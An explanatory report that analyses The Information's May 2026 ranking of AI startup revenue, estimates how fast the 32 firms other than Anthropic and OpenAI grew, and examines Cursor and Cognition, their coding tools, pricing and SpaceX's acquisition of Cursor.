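# AI startups beyond Anthropic and OpenAI in The Information's May 2026 revenue ranking

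## What did The Information count, and who are the other 32 companies?

The Information is a subscription news site that covers the technology industry. Its Generative AI Database lists companies that sell generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or sound) or products built on it. Every few months, its reporters add up the revenue of the leading startups in the database. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, account for most of the total.

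The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, by Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo (17 May 2026), covered 34 startups with nearly $80 billion in combined annualized revenue. That is $6.6 billion a month, 112% more than six months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI took about 89% of the total, up 4.5 percentage points over the same period. The other 32 companies shared the remaining 11%, a little under $9 billion. When MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) relayed the figures the next morning, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had responded to its request for comment.

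### What annualized revenue measures

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. If a company sells $20 million of subscriptions in January, $30 million in February, $40 million in March and $50 million in April, its annualized revenue in April is $600 million (twelve times $50 million), though it has taken in only $140 million since the start of the year. The $600 million will match a real year's sales only if monthly sales stay at April's level. For a company growing this fast, the figure probably understates sales for the coming year and greatly overstates sales for the past year.

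The Information made the same point in its 2025 count, when the total had just passed $15 billion. Efrati warned that this was "not the same as $15 billion in actual revenue". The figure meant that the companies had together brought in about $1.25 billion in May 2025.

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is a narrower measure that counts only the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, says ARR excludes one-off sales, but expects the two measures to be close for most AI companies. They differ more when a lot of a company's revenue is irregular. If the company above earned $10 million of its April revenue from a single custom project, its annualized revenue would still be $600 million, but its ARR would be $480 million. Usage-based pricing, where customers pay for the amount of work the AI does, makes the distinction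 less clear, because a heavy month may not repeat and companies differ on whether to call that revenue recurring. Many companies use "ARR" for either measure, and so does the press. For example, Hwang, who reported on the May ranking for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, writes that three companies exceed $500 million in annualized revenue, then cites their ARR as support.

Neither number is revenue in the accounting sense, meaning what a company earned over a past period. Private companies rarely publish accounts, so outsiders depend on what the companies announce and what reporters find out.

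Reported revenue figures can be wrong by a wide margin. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference is more than twice the combined annualized revenue of the other 32 companies.

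If a mistake like that had inflated the two leaders' combined figure of roughly $70 billion in the May ranking by $20 billion, their correct share would be about 85% instead of 89%. That is still a large majority, but most of the 4.5-point rise would be gone. The leaders' large share is therefore a much safer finding than its increase.

Later reporting gives some support to the May figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts actual revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. The total is $18.3 billion, or about $73 billion annualized, which is close to the May estimate. No comparable check exists for most of the other 32 companies.

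### Who could be in the sample

The Information counted startups that sell AI applications or access to the models behind them. A model developer trains general AI models and sells access to them, or sells products built on them. An application company sells a finished product built on AI models, which it may train itself or rent from another company. Anthropic and OpenAI are model developers that also sell finished products, such as ChatGPT. Cursor, which sells a tool for writing software, is an application company. A company that trains a specialised model for voices or songs and sells the result as a product is also an application company, because its model is not a general one.

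The two kinds of company are also each other's customers, so adding up their sales counts some money twice. Hwang notes that most AI applications run at least partly on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it to use a model (the amounts are invented), the two companies report $160 in combined revenue, although the programmer spent only $100. DigitalToday pointed out this double counting in an earlier edition of the ranking, for Cursor and the search company Perplexity.

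Correcting for the double counting could lower or raise the 89%, depending on what the share is meant to measure. If it is meant to show where customers spend their money, the $60 should be subtracted from Anthropic's total, which lowers the leaders' share. Subtracting it from Cursor's total instead would show which company ends up with the money, and would raise the leaders' share. The Information's figures are also gross in that they include money Anthropic and OpenAI owe to cloud partners.

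The Information left two groups of AI sellers out of its count. The first is startups that rent out servers with Nvidia's AI chips. Nine days after the ranking, The Information gave Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI as examples of such firms, which rent Nvidia servers to app developers and help them customise open-source models. By that description, all three fall outside the count. Baseten was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of $11 billion, the same as the February valuation of ElevenLabs, one of the better-known companies among the other 32.

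The second excluded group is public companies, meaning those whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The most important are Google and Microsoft, which both sell a great deal of AI. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, so a ranking that applied the same rule strictly today would have to drop its largest member.

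The Information also did not count every startup that qualified by type. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, the fullest public account of the article, says the database covers more than 700 software and services companies. The 34 are "leading" ones, but neither MediaPost nor Hwang gives the minimum revenue for inclusion.

The cut-off may not matter much to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share, because small companies add little to a total dominated by those two. *Introducing the 2025 Intelligent Applications 40* (2025), from the venture capital firm Madrona, cited an analysis of 18 companies, each with more than $50 million in annualized revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 88% of the $18.5 billion total. That share was almost the same as in The Information's ranking, although the sample was about half the size and came from the previous year.

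### Which of the other 32 can be named

The full list is behind The Information's paywall, and public accounts of the May edition name only four of the other 32 companies. MediaPost and Hwang both report that Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition had passed $500 million in annualized revenue since December, joining Cursor.

The top ten in an earlier edition consisted of the two leaders, the same four companies, and four more: Midjourney, Lovable, Suno and xAI. DigitalToday described that edition in an undated article that, judging by its figures, comes from about January 2026.

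| Company | What it sells | Edition in which it is named | Annualized revenue reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A tool for writing software | January and May 2026 | Above $1 billion (January) |
| Cognition | Devin, an AI coding tool | January and May 2026 | Above $500 million (May) |
| ElevenLabs | AI-generated voices | January and May 2026 | Above $500 million (May) |
| Perplexity | AI search | January and May 2026 | Above $500 million (May) |
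| Suno | AI-generated music | January 2026 | Above $200 million (January) |
| Midjourney | AI-generated images | January 2026 | Not given |
| Lovable | A tool for building apps from a written description | January 2026 | Not given |
| xAI | General AI models, including Grok | January 2026 | Not given |

Suno, Midjourney and Lovable very likely stayed in the group, since a company in the top ten would have had to shrink or be sold to fall out of the top 34 within months. xAI is less certain. By May it had become part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and a headline on The Information's page listing the ranking already used the name "SpaceXAI". Efrati and Palazzolo may have stopped treating it as a separate startup. This matters because xAI is the only one of these eight that is a model developer in the sense used above.

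OpenEvidence may be a ninth, though its place in the May group is unconfirmed. It runs a medical chatbot for doctors and makes its money from advertising. DigitalToday reported an estimated $150 million in annualized revenue for the company at the end of 2025. The same article mentions 13 app developers that had passed $100 million within six months, but names only a few of them. At least 24 of the other 32 companies have not been publicly named, and guessing them from lists of well-funded startups would be a mistake, because a startup can raise a lot of money without having much revenue.

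The known figures allow a rough estimate for the unnamed companies. If Cursor was still above $1 billion in May, the four companies in both editions had at least $2.5 billion between them. That leaves at most about $6.2 billion for the remaining 28, or an average of about $220 million each. The true average is lower if the four had more than $2.5 billion combined.

The January edition points to a steep drop within the group as well. Its top ten took 94% of all the revenue and the two leaders nearly 85%, so the eight companies in the table had about 9% and everyone below them about 6%. (DigitalToday's wording makes the 85% a share of the top ten only. The May article implies a share of 84.5% of the whole group six months earlier, which suggests that the wording is a slip.)

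### Errors in second-hand reports

The 34 startups' combined revenue of close to $80 billion is an annualized figure, but The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* calls it "annual revenue". The startups had not earned that much in any year. Six months before the article, their annualized revenue was about $37 billion, so their actual sales over the preceding twelve months must have been far below $80 billion.

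Efrati and Palazzolo measured the 112% increase over six months, not a year. A group that grew by 112% in each half of a year would end the year about four and a half times as large, compared with a little over twice as large if it grew by 112% over the whole year.

The summaries contradict each other on what the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital believes. Hwang and The Decoder list Sequoia among those who expect most of the value in AI to go to model developers. MediaPost reports that Sequoia expects models to become interchangeable and the lasting profit to go to applications. The ranking is therefore not reliable evidence of Sequoia's opinion unless Sequoia's own statements confirm it.

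None of these summaries gives separate dollar figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, but other reports allow a rough estimate. According to the article, as quoted by MediaPost, Anthropic accounted for "about half" of the total and had recently overtaken OpenAI. MarketScale, citing Forbes, also puts Anthropic ahead, with a run rate above $30 billion in early April, against more than $25 billion for OpenAI in late February. On 26 May, The Information estimated that Anthropic was probably generating at least 35% more revenue than OpenAI. Dividing the two leaders' combined revenue of about $70 billion in that proportion gives Anthropic about $40 billion, or half of the total for all 34 companies, and OpenAI about $30 billion. OpenAI's revenue was therefore more than three times that of the other 32 companies combined.

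## How fast did the other 32 grow while their share fell?

The other 32 companies increased their combined annualized revenue by about 50% in six months. Their share of the total fell because Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by about 123% over the same period. Neither MediaPost nor Hwang gives these growth rates, but the rates follow from the totals and shares that both relay.

### The growth calculation

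The other 32 startups' combined revenue grew by about 50% in the six months to May 2026, from about $5.8 billion to $8.8 billion. The two leaders' revenue grew by about 123%, from about $31.9 billion to $71.2 billion. These figures come from the total revenue and the leaders' share of it. The total grew by 112% to $80 billion, so it was about $37.7 billion six months earlier ($80 billion ÷ 2.12). The leaders' share rose by 4.5 points, from 84.5% to 89%, so the other 32 companies' share fell from 15.5% to 11%.

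The gap is much wider in dollars. The 34 companies added about $42 billion in annualized revenue, of which the other 32 added about $3 billion, or 7%.

Growth of 50% in six months is still very fast. A group that kept it up for a year would grow by about 125%. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, write that growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for a tech company with more than $1 billion in revenue. (The comparison flatters the other 32 somewhat. Most of them are far below $1 billion, and small companies double more easily than large ones.)

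Rounding hardly affects the result. The exact value of "nearly $80 billion" doesn't matter because the total cancels out. The other 32 companies' revenue grew by a factor of 2.12 × 11 / 15.5, or about 1.5. The rounding of the 89% matters a little. If the exact share was 88.5%, the other 32 went from 16% to 11.5% of the total and grew by 52%. If it was 89.5%, they went from 15% to 10.5% and grew by 48%. Even if rounding in the 112% and the 4.5 points added as much error as possible, growth would stay between about 47% and 53%.

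The choice of companies is a bigger problem. The Information chose 34 startups that were leading in May, so the 50% probably overstates how fast AI startups in general grew. A startup that did well in late 2025 and then stalled could have dropped off the list, while one that took off over the winter would be on it, with its small earlier revenue as the starting point. This doesn't affect the two leaders' figure, since any version of the list would have included them. MediaPost reports that the 4.5-point rise compares the two leaders' share "in the same group" at both dates. If so, none of the 50% comes from adding new companies to the list.

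### Anthropic's part in the shift

The combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI hides a large difference between them. OpenAI had $21.4 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*. Anthropic had $9 billion at that point, according to You and Bye. Their total of $30.4 billion is within 5% of the $31.9 billion implied by the calculation above for the start of the six months.

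Six months before the May article was mid-November, but the implied figure is slightly above what the two leaders had at the end of December. The Information's starting point was therefore probably closer to the end of the year. If so, the other 32 grew by 50% in only about five months.

Based on the rough split in the previous section, Anthropic had about $40 billion in annualized revenue by May and OpenAI had about $30 billion. Anthropic's revenue had more than quadrupled since the end of 2025, while OpenAI's had grown by about 40%, slightly less than that of the other 32. OpenAI's actual second-quarter sales suggest a lower figure for the company, about $27 billion a year.

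The other 32 lost share to Anthropic, not to OpenAI. Excluding Anthropic, they had about 21% of revenue at the start and about 23% in May. The OpenAI figure is too rough to trust a two-point difference, but there is no sign that the other 32 fell behind OpenAI.

Some of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting. You and Bye note that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its share. This raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's at any one date, but it would explain a quadrupling only if Anthropic had moved an enormous part of its sales to cloud platforms within a few months.

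The possible explanation You and Bye offer is coding agents, AI programs that write and change software with little supervision. These may have reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Cursor and Cognition, two of the four largest of the other 32, also sell coding tools, so they were already competing in the market where demand rose most.

### Comparison with earlier editions

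The Information's June 2025 count provides a third data point. OpenAI had $10 billion of the $15 billion total and Anthropic had $3 billion, leaving about $2 billion for everyone else. The table also includes an 18-company analysis that Madrona cited in 2025. Madrona does not say who made it, so it is unclear whether it is an edition of the same ranking.

| Date of the count | Companies | Total | Two leaders | Two leaders' share | All others |
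|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Not given | $15 billion | $13 billion | 87% | $2 billion |
| About August 2025 (cited by Madrona) | 18 | $18.5 billion | $16.3 billion | 88% | $2.2 billion |
| Six months before the May 2026 edition | 34 | $37.7 billion | $31.9 billion | 84.5% | $5.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 34 | $80 billion | $71.2 billion | 89% | $8.8 billion |

On these figures, the other startups' revenue almost tripled between June 2025 and the end of the year, while the two leaders' revenue grew to about two and a half times its June level. In the following months, the others grew by half and the two leaders more than doubled. The others also added less revenue in the second period, about $3 billion compared with $3.8 billion in the first. Taken literally, the figures show the two leaders growing at nearly the same pace as before while everyone else slowed sharply.

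That reading is too strong, because the sample changed. When a company joins the list, all of its revenue looks like growth. The Information listed 32 companies in its January edition and 34 in May. If it listed fewer in June 2025, part of the near-tripling came from adding companies. The 16 smaller companies in the analysis that Madrona cited had combined revenue of about $2.2 billion, with more than $50 million each. Adding another 16 companies with $50 million each would have raised that total by $800 million, or more than a third, without any company selling more.

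The June 2025 figures are also rounded to whole billions, which can greatly change a remainder as small as $2 billion. If the total was really $15.4 billion and the two leaders had exactly $13 billion, the others had $2.4 billion and the leaders' share was 84.4%, almost the same as at the end of the year. The dip from 87% to 84.5% may therefore not have happened. The later rise to 89% is more certain, since The Information compared the same companies at both dates.

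The January 2026 edition is harder to reconcile with these figures. The Information reported then that the combined revenue of 32 companies had grown from $15 billion to "more than $30 billion" in seven months. But the two leaders alone had about $30.4 billion at the end of December, and their share of roughly 85% implies about $36 billion for the whole list. Either the January count used revenue from some months earlier, or $30 billion was very cautious rounding. The two companies that joined the list between January and May are unlikely to account for the gap, because they would have needed several billion dollars between them, and Cursor, the largest company after the two leaders, was already on the January list.

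The 50% estimate is better than one based on comparing the headlines. If the total was $30 billion in January and the others had the same 15.5% share, they had about $4.7 billion and grew by almost 90% in four months. But the total would then have grown by 167%, which contradicts the 112% The Information reported in May.

Over the whole period of about a year, the others' revenue grew from about $2 billion to $8.8 billion, a little more than fourfold. The two leaders' revenue grew about five and a half times. Their combined share was between 84% and 89% in every count, so revenue was about as concentrated in June 2025 as in May 2026. The big change was between the two leaders, as OpenAI's share of all the revenue fell from two thirds in June 2025 to less than 40% in May 2026.

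### How revenue is spread within the 32

The $8.8 billion is very unevenly divided. Press reports have put Cursor's annualized revenue at $2.7 billion. If that was right for May, Cursor alone accounted for about 31% of the total. Cognition, ElevenLabs and Perplexity had each passed $500 million, which would bring the four companies' combined revenue to at least $4.2 billion, or nearly half the total.

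That leaves at most $4.6 billion for the remaining 28, or an average of about $165 million each. The $220 million estimate in the previous section was based on only the $1 billion that Cursor had passed by January. At $40 billion a year, Anthropic took in $165 million about every day and a half.

No other company in the group is likely to be near Cursor's size. Every other dedicated model developer, including the French company Mistral and xAI before SpaceX bought it, was below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026 (You and Bye). MediaPost and Hwang name only four companies above $500 million, so the 28 were presumably all below that. Suno had more than $200 million in January and was probably still above the average in May, which would put others below the average.

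Revenue declined similarly down the ranking in the January edition. Of the $37.7 billion total, the eight companies just below the two leaders had 9%, which averaged about $425 million each, and the last 22 had 6%, which averaged a little over $100 million each. This fits DigitalToday's report that 13 app developers had passed $100 million in the preceding six months, so many companies on the list had only just reached that size.

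Revenue at the 28 companies outside the four largest grew by an estimated 20% at most, compared with 50% for the whole group. Around the turn of the year, Cursor had about $1 billion in revenue, Cognition $400 million and ElevenLabs $330 million, according to DigitalToday. Perplexity probably had no more than $300 million, since Hwang, citing the Financial Times, reports that it passed $450 million in March after a 50% jump in a month. The four therefore had about $2 billion of the group's $5.8 billion, which left about $3.8 billion for the other 28. In May, those 28 had at most $4.6 billion.

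If this estimate is right, a typical company in the group grew much more slowly than the group as a whole, and the four largest earned most of the new revenue. But the estimate depends heavily on Cursor's revenue. If Cursor had $2 billion in May instead of $2.7 billion, the 28 had $5.3 billion and grew by up to 40%. The Information's subscribers can presumably check the list to settle this. From the public figures, we can safely conclude only that the 28 grew more slowly than the four.

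### Totals since May

According to You and Bye, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $55 billion at the end of March 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it grew at a steady rate, it was about $70 billion in mid-May, close to the $71 billion in the ranking. The August total consists of more than $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts behind such totals are too uncertain for anyone to take growth calculations literally.

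OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its own projections. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* attributes the $50 billion figure to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. That figure is consistent with the corrected one that Mills reported in October. November may have been unusually weak, because OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users for new models it released on the 17th. OpenAI's revenue was still about two thirds higher than in May.

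There is no comparable August total for the other 32, because The Information does not seem to have published another edition since May and nobody else appears to add up the same companies. As a rough projection, with the two leaders at $105 billion in August, the other 32 would have needed about $13 billion to keep their 11% share. That is almost 50% more than in May, and they would have had three months to reach it instead of six. At their earlier pace they would have reached about $10.8 billion, or 9% of the total, though they may have sped up or slowed down since.

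Several other totals look like substitutes, but they cover different companies or measure something else:

- The research newsletter Exponential View estimated the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, as You and Bye report. This estimate removes double counting, which the ranking does not. It also covers the whole industry, so subtracting the two leaders would leave companies such as Google and Microsoft mixed in with the startups.
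- China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as the two leaders combined, according to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The other 32 earned about 12% as much as the two leaders in May. The two groups are close in size by coincidence.
- Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) covers a hundred private AI companies and gives a total of around $3.5 trillion, but that is their valuation and not their revenue. Buchanan calculates that AI labs account for $1.97 trillion of it, or about 55%, which is a far smaller share than the two leaders have of revenue in the ranking.

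## What do Cursor and Cognition sell, and how do they compete with their own suppliers?

Cursor and Cognition sell AI tools for writing software. Both rent models for their products from companies that also sell coding tools, including some of their strongest competitors. Cursor stopped being a startup on 14 August 2026, when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, but this section calls it Cursor throughout because most of the events below happened under that name.

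### What the two products do

A program consists of text files, often thousands of them, called a codebase. Cursor is an editor with built-in AI for those files, roughly what a word processor is for documents. Cognition sells Devin, an agent that takes a description of a whole job, works on it alone and returns finished code for a person to check.

Suppose a programmer has to add sales tax to the prices an online shop displays. She opens the file that calculates the total in Cursor and starts typing. After a few characters, the editor suggests the rest of the line, and she presses Tab to accept it. The suggestion comes from one of Cursor's own models. Suggestions have to appear almost instantly, many times an hour, so a small, fast model suits the task better than a large rented one.

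For the rest of the job, she types a request into a chat panel, such as "show the tax at checkout and on the receipt", and picks a model from a menu. Then:

1. Cursor's software finds the relevant files and sends them to the model along with her request.
2. If she picked one of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models, the work goes to that company, and Cursor pays for it. If she picked Composer, Cursor's own model does the work.
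3. The model replies with changes to the files, or asks for something else, such as another file or a run of the shop's automatic tests.
4. Cursor's software carries out the reply and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the job is done.
5. The programmer reads the changes and keeps or rejects them.

Programmers call the software around the model a harness. It matters a lot to the result, since the same model does better or worse depending on which files it gets and how it can test its work. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits the harness with making Cursor popular. SpaceX now uses it in its own terminal tool too, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). (A terminal is a window where programmers type commands.)

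Customers with their own OpenAI account can connect it to Cursor and use GPT models in the chat panel, but Tab suggestions still come from Cursor's models. Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article, attributes this to Cursor's documentation.

With Devin, the programmer could send the same request as a message in Slack, the workplace chat service. Devin works on a separate computer in the cloud with its own copy of the codebase. It plans the change, edits the files, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can read and merge into the real codebase. The loop is much like Cursor's, but nobody has to approve the steps. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) also describes setting Devin to start jobs automatically in response to events in Slack or in the systems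 where programmers store code and track bugs.

It is harder to trace which model does what inside Devin, because Cognition combines several models, including its own, and does not specify which steps each one handles. Rented models are clearly important to Devin. In September 2025, Cognition described rebuilding it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the new model behaved too differently for the old design.

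The two products have become more alike. Cognition has owned the code editor Windsurf since 2025, and Cursor's newly rewritten agent window can run dozens or hundreds of agents at once, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

### Revenue at Cursor

Cursor passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in late 2025. That November, it raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion, according to the market research firm ABI Research. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies, put its annualized revenue at $2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and press reports in May put it at $2.7 billion.

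For June, ABI Research gives a reported $4 billion in ARR, while Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* gives about $2.6 billion, but only for sales to businesses. If the total was still $2.7 billion, individual subscribers were paying only about $100 million a year, which is about 400,000 people at $20 a month, the price of Cursor's basic paid plan in 2025. A total of $4 billion would mean individuals were paying $1.4 billion, which would take nearly six million subscribers at that price. The true total was probably between $2.7 billion and $4 billion.

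Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网, which cites SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That period is 48 days, so a year at the same pace would bring in about $4.6 billion. The $608 million is reported revenue, so it is more reliable than any of the run rates.

| Date | Cursor | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
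| June 2025 | Not given | $73 million |
| Around the turn of the year | Above $1 billion | About $400 million |
| May 2026 | $2.7 billion (press reports) | $492 million |
| June 2026 | Up to $4 billion (reports differ) | Not given |
| September 2026 | About $4.6 billion (average since 14 August) | Nearly $900 million |
| Early December 2026 | Not given | Above $1.4 billion |

If Cursor's revenue had already reached $3.5 billion in May, the 28 companies outside the group's four largest would not have grown since the start of the year. It seems more likely that Cursor added most of its extra revenue after the ranking came out, or that The Information used a lower figure for Cursor.

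### Cognition's revenue and the purchase of Windsurf

Cognition's revenue grew from $73 million in June 2025 to $492 million in May 2026, nearly sevenfold. Some of that growth came from buying Windsurf, which made a code editor similar to Cursor. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but that deal collapsed. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and paid about $2.4 billion, mainly to license its technology. In July 2025, Cognition agreed to buy what was left, including the product, the brand and the customers.

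Cognition put Windsurf's ARR at $82 million when it announced the purchase. Its own was $73 million, so the deal alone more than doubled its revenue. The combined business grew from about $155 million to a little over three times that by May 2026, which is very fast but much less than sevenfold.

The Windsurf purchase accounts for $82 million, or about a fifth, of the $419 million that Cognition added over those eleven months. The rest came from later sales, though not necessarily of Devin. Cognition could sell Devin to Windsurf's customers and Windsurf to its own, and it gives only one revenue figure for the whole company.

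The purchase happened before the six months covered by the ranking, so it does not affect Cognition's growth in that period. Cognition grew by less than a quarter from about $400 million around the turn of the year to May, compared with about 50% for the other 32 companies as a group. It may have been slightly below the $500 million that Hwang reports from the ranking, since Cognition itself gave a figure of $492 million for its funding round that month. Most of its growth came after May. It was at nearly $900 million by 8 September, and on 3 December it announced that it had passed $1.4 billion (Cognition, 2026).

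Cursor has also bought companies. It was buying one the day before SpaceX took it over, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. A company the size of Windsurf would have added only a few percent to Cursor's revenue.

### Competition from Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's. Both do the kind of work described above. They read a codebase, change it, run the tests and correct their own mistakes.

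Claude Code was probably a larger business than Cursor by early 2026. Anthropic released it for general use in May 2025, about two years after Cursor's product came out, and announced annualized revenue of more than $500 million that September, $1 billion in December and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Cursor also had about $1 billion in late 2025, but PitchBook's figure for it a few months later was $2 billion.

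Anthropic's total sales to programmers were larger than Claude Code's revenue alone, because Anthropic also gets paid when a Cursor customer picks Claude.

Codex is harder to compare because OpenAI includes it in ChatGPT subscriptions that people also buy for other reasons. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month. A developer who tries Codex once on an existing subscription counts toward that total but adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue.

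Anthropic and OpenAI pay what it costs to run their own models, while Cursor and Cognition pay the prices their suppliers set. Anthropic and OpenAI can also design a new model and its harness together. But Cursor and Cognition can switch to another lab's model on the day it becomes the best one, while Anthropic has little reason to offer competitors' models in Claude Code.

Cursor and Cognition still grew. Cursor's revenue more than doubled between late 2025 and May 2026, while Claude Code was also growing quickly. Spending on coding tools was rising fast enough for both products to grow. We can't tell from the figures how much Cursor would have sold without Claude Code.

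### Their own models, a choice of models and new prices

Both companies responded by training their own models. Cursor released Composer and Cognition released SWE-1.5 on the same day in October 2025, and both companies emphasised speed. Cognition trained SWE-1.5 on top of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, subject to its licence). This is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, and lets the company concentrate on the skills its product needs.

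A bigger model takes far more computing power, which Cursor agreed to get from SpaceX in April 2026. The deal let Cursor train Composer 2.5 on Colossus, SpaceX's cluster of Nvidia chips, ABI Research reports. Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceX's AI business, came out in July, and Cursor was already offering it in its editor by August, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). When SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, Cursor said it would have the computing power "to build stronger models that are also more economical to run", according to *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026). Lower running costs matter because Cursor does not have to pay a competitor for requests that Composer handles.

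Both companies still pay to use other companies' models, and both use the choice of models as a selling point. Cognition calls itself an "independent agent lab" that does not tie customers to one provider. Developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Looking neutral is harder now that the product carries the name of SpaceX's own models, Grok. But the terminal tool still supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones, AlternativeTo reports.

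SpaceX is also trying to win customers directly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its terminal tool, Grok Build, can import a programmer's Claude Code settings and continue sessions that began in Claude Code or Codex, according to 凤凰网. This makes it easy to switch to Grok Build, though customers could leave just as easily if competitors add the same feature.

Cursor also changed its pricing. Its $20 plan used to include 500 requests a month to the better models. That worked badly once people started giving agents long jobs, because a request that ran a rented model for half an hour could count the same as a one-line question. In June 2025, Cursor replaced the allowance with $20 worth of usage at the model developers' own prices. Some customers used it up quickly and got unexpected bills. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised in July and offered refunds.

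In April 2025, Cognition cut the entry price of Devin from $500 a month to $20, with charges that rise with the amount of work, measured in "agent compute units". Usage-based pricing protects a company from the cost of serving heavy users, but it also makes revenue depend on how much work each customer sends.

Recent figures from Cognition suggest that the work is getting cheaper. Between September and early December 2026, the number of Devin's pull requests that customers merged each day rose by 95%, while the run rate rose by about 56%, going by the figures Cognition gives. Revenue per merged pull request therefore fell by about a fifth. Over the same period, Cognition made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient, which may explain much of the fall. (The comparison is rough, since customers also pay for work that doesn't end in a pull request, such as security scans.)

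A Morgan Stanley report suggests that Cursor could one day charge for work delivered instead of for each user, according to *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition* (Forrester, 2026). The bank's forecast of $33 billion in ARR for Cursor in 2030 does not account for this change, but would still require about seven times the revenue Cursor was bringing in during August and September.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

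In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion to work together, WTOP (2026) reports. Cursor was reportedly already raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation, according to PitchBook. SpaceX went public in June and chose the purchase within days. It paid in stock, according to *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026). The deal took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

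PitchBook expected SpaceX to buy Cursor under the April agreement only if Cursor could use Colossus to train a coding model as good as those behind Codex and Claude Code. Otherwise, it expected SpaceX to pay the $10 billion and not buy the company.

It is a weak sign, because SpaceX had other good reasons to buy. Dropping the deal would have cost $10 billion, so going ahead cost only $50 billion more. SpaceX's shares had also risen from $135 at the listing to $211.27, according to Stockopedia. At the higher price, $60 billion came to about 284 million shares instead of 444 million, so existing shareholders gave up a smaller part of the company.

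SpaceX also needed customers for its AI business, which it had acquired with xAI in February. Advisor Perspectives reports that the business had sold little to companies and had been through several rounds of job cuts. Cursor's reach among expert software engineers probably attracted SpaceX, according to WTOP. That reach would have made Cursor useful to SpaceX even if Cursor's next model had disappointed.

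So far, Cursor is a small part of SpaceX's AI sales. Those sales reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Cursor contributed $608 million, or about 8%, although its sales were included for only half the quarter. Gerut also attributes the growth partly to computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. If those reports are right, Anthropic is a customer of Cursor's owner as well as Cursor's supplier and competitor.

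The purchase also makes Cursor ineligible for the ranking, because The Information leaves out public companies and Cursor is now part of one. Without Cursor's $2.7 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had about 92% of the May total instead of 89%, with no change in customer spending.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November and to withhold new ones until then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed ownership.

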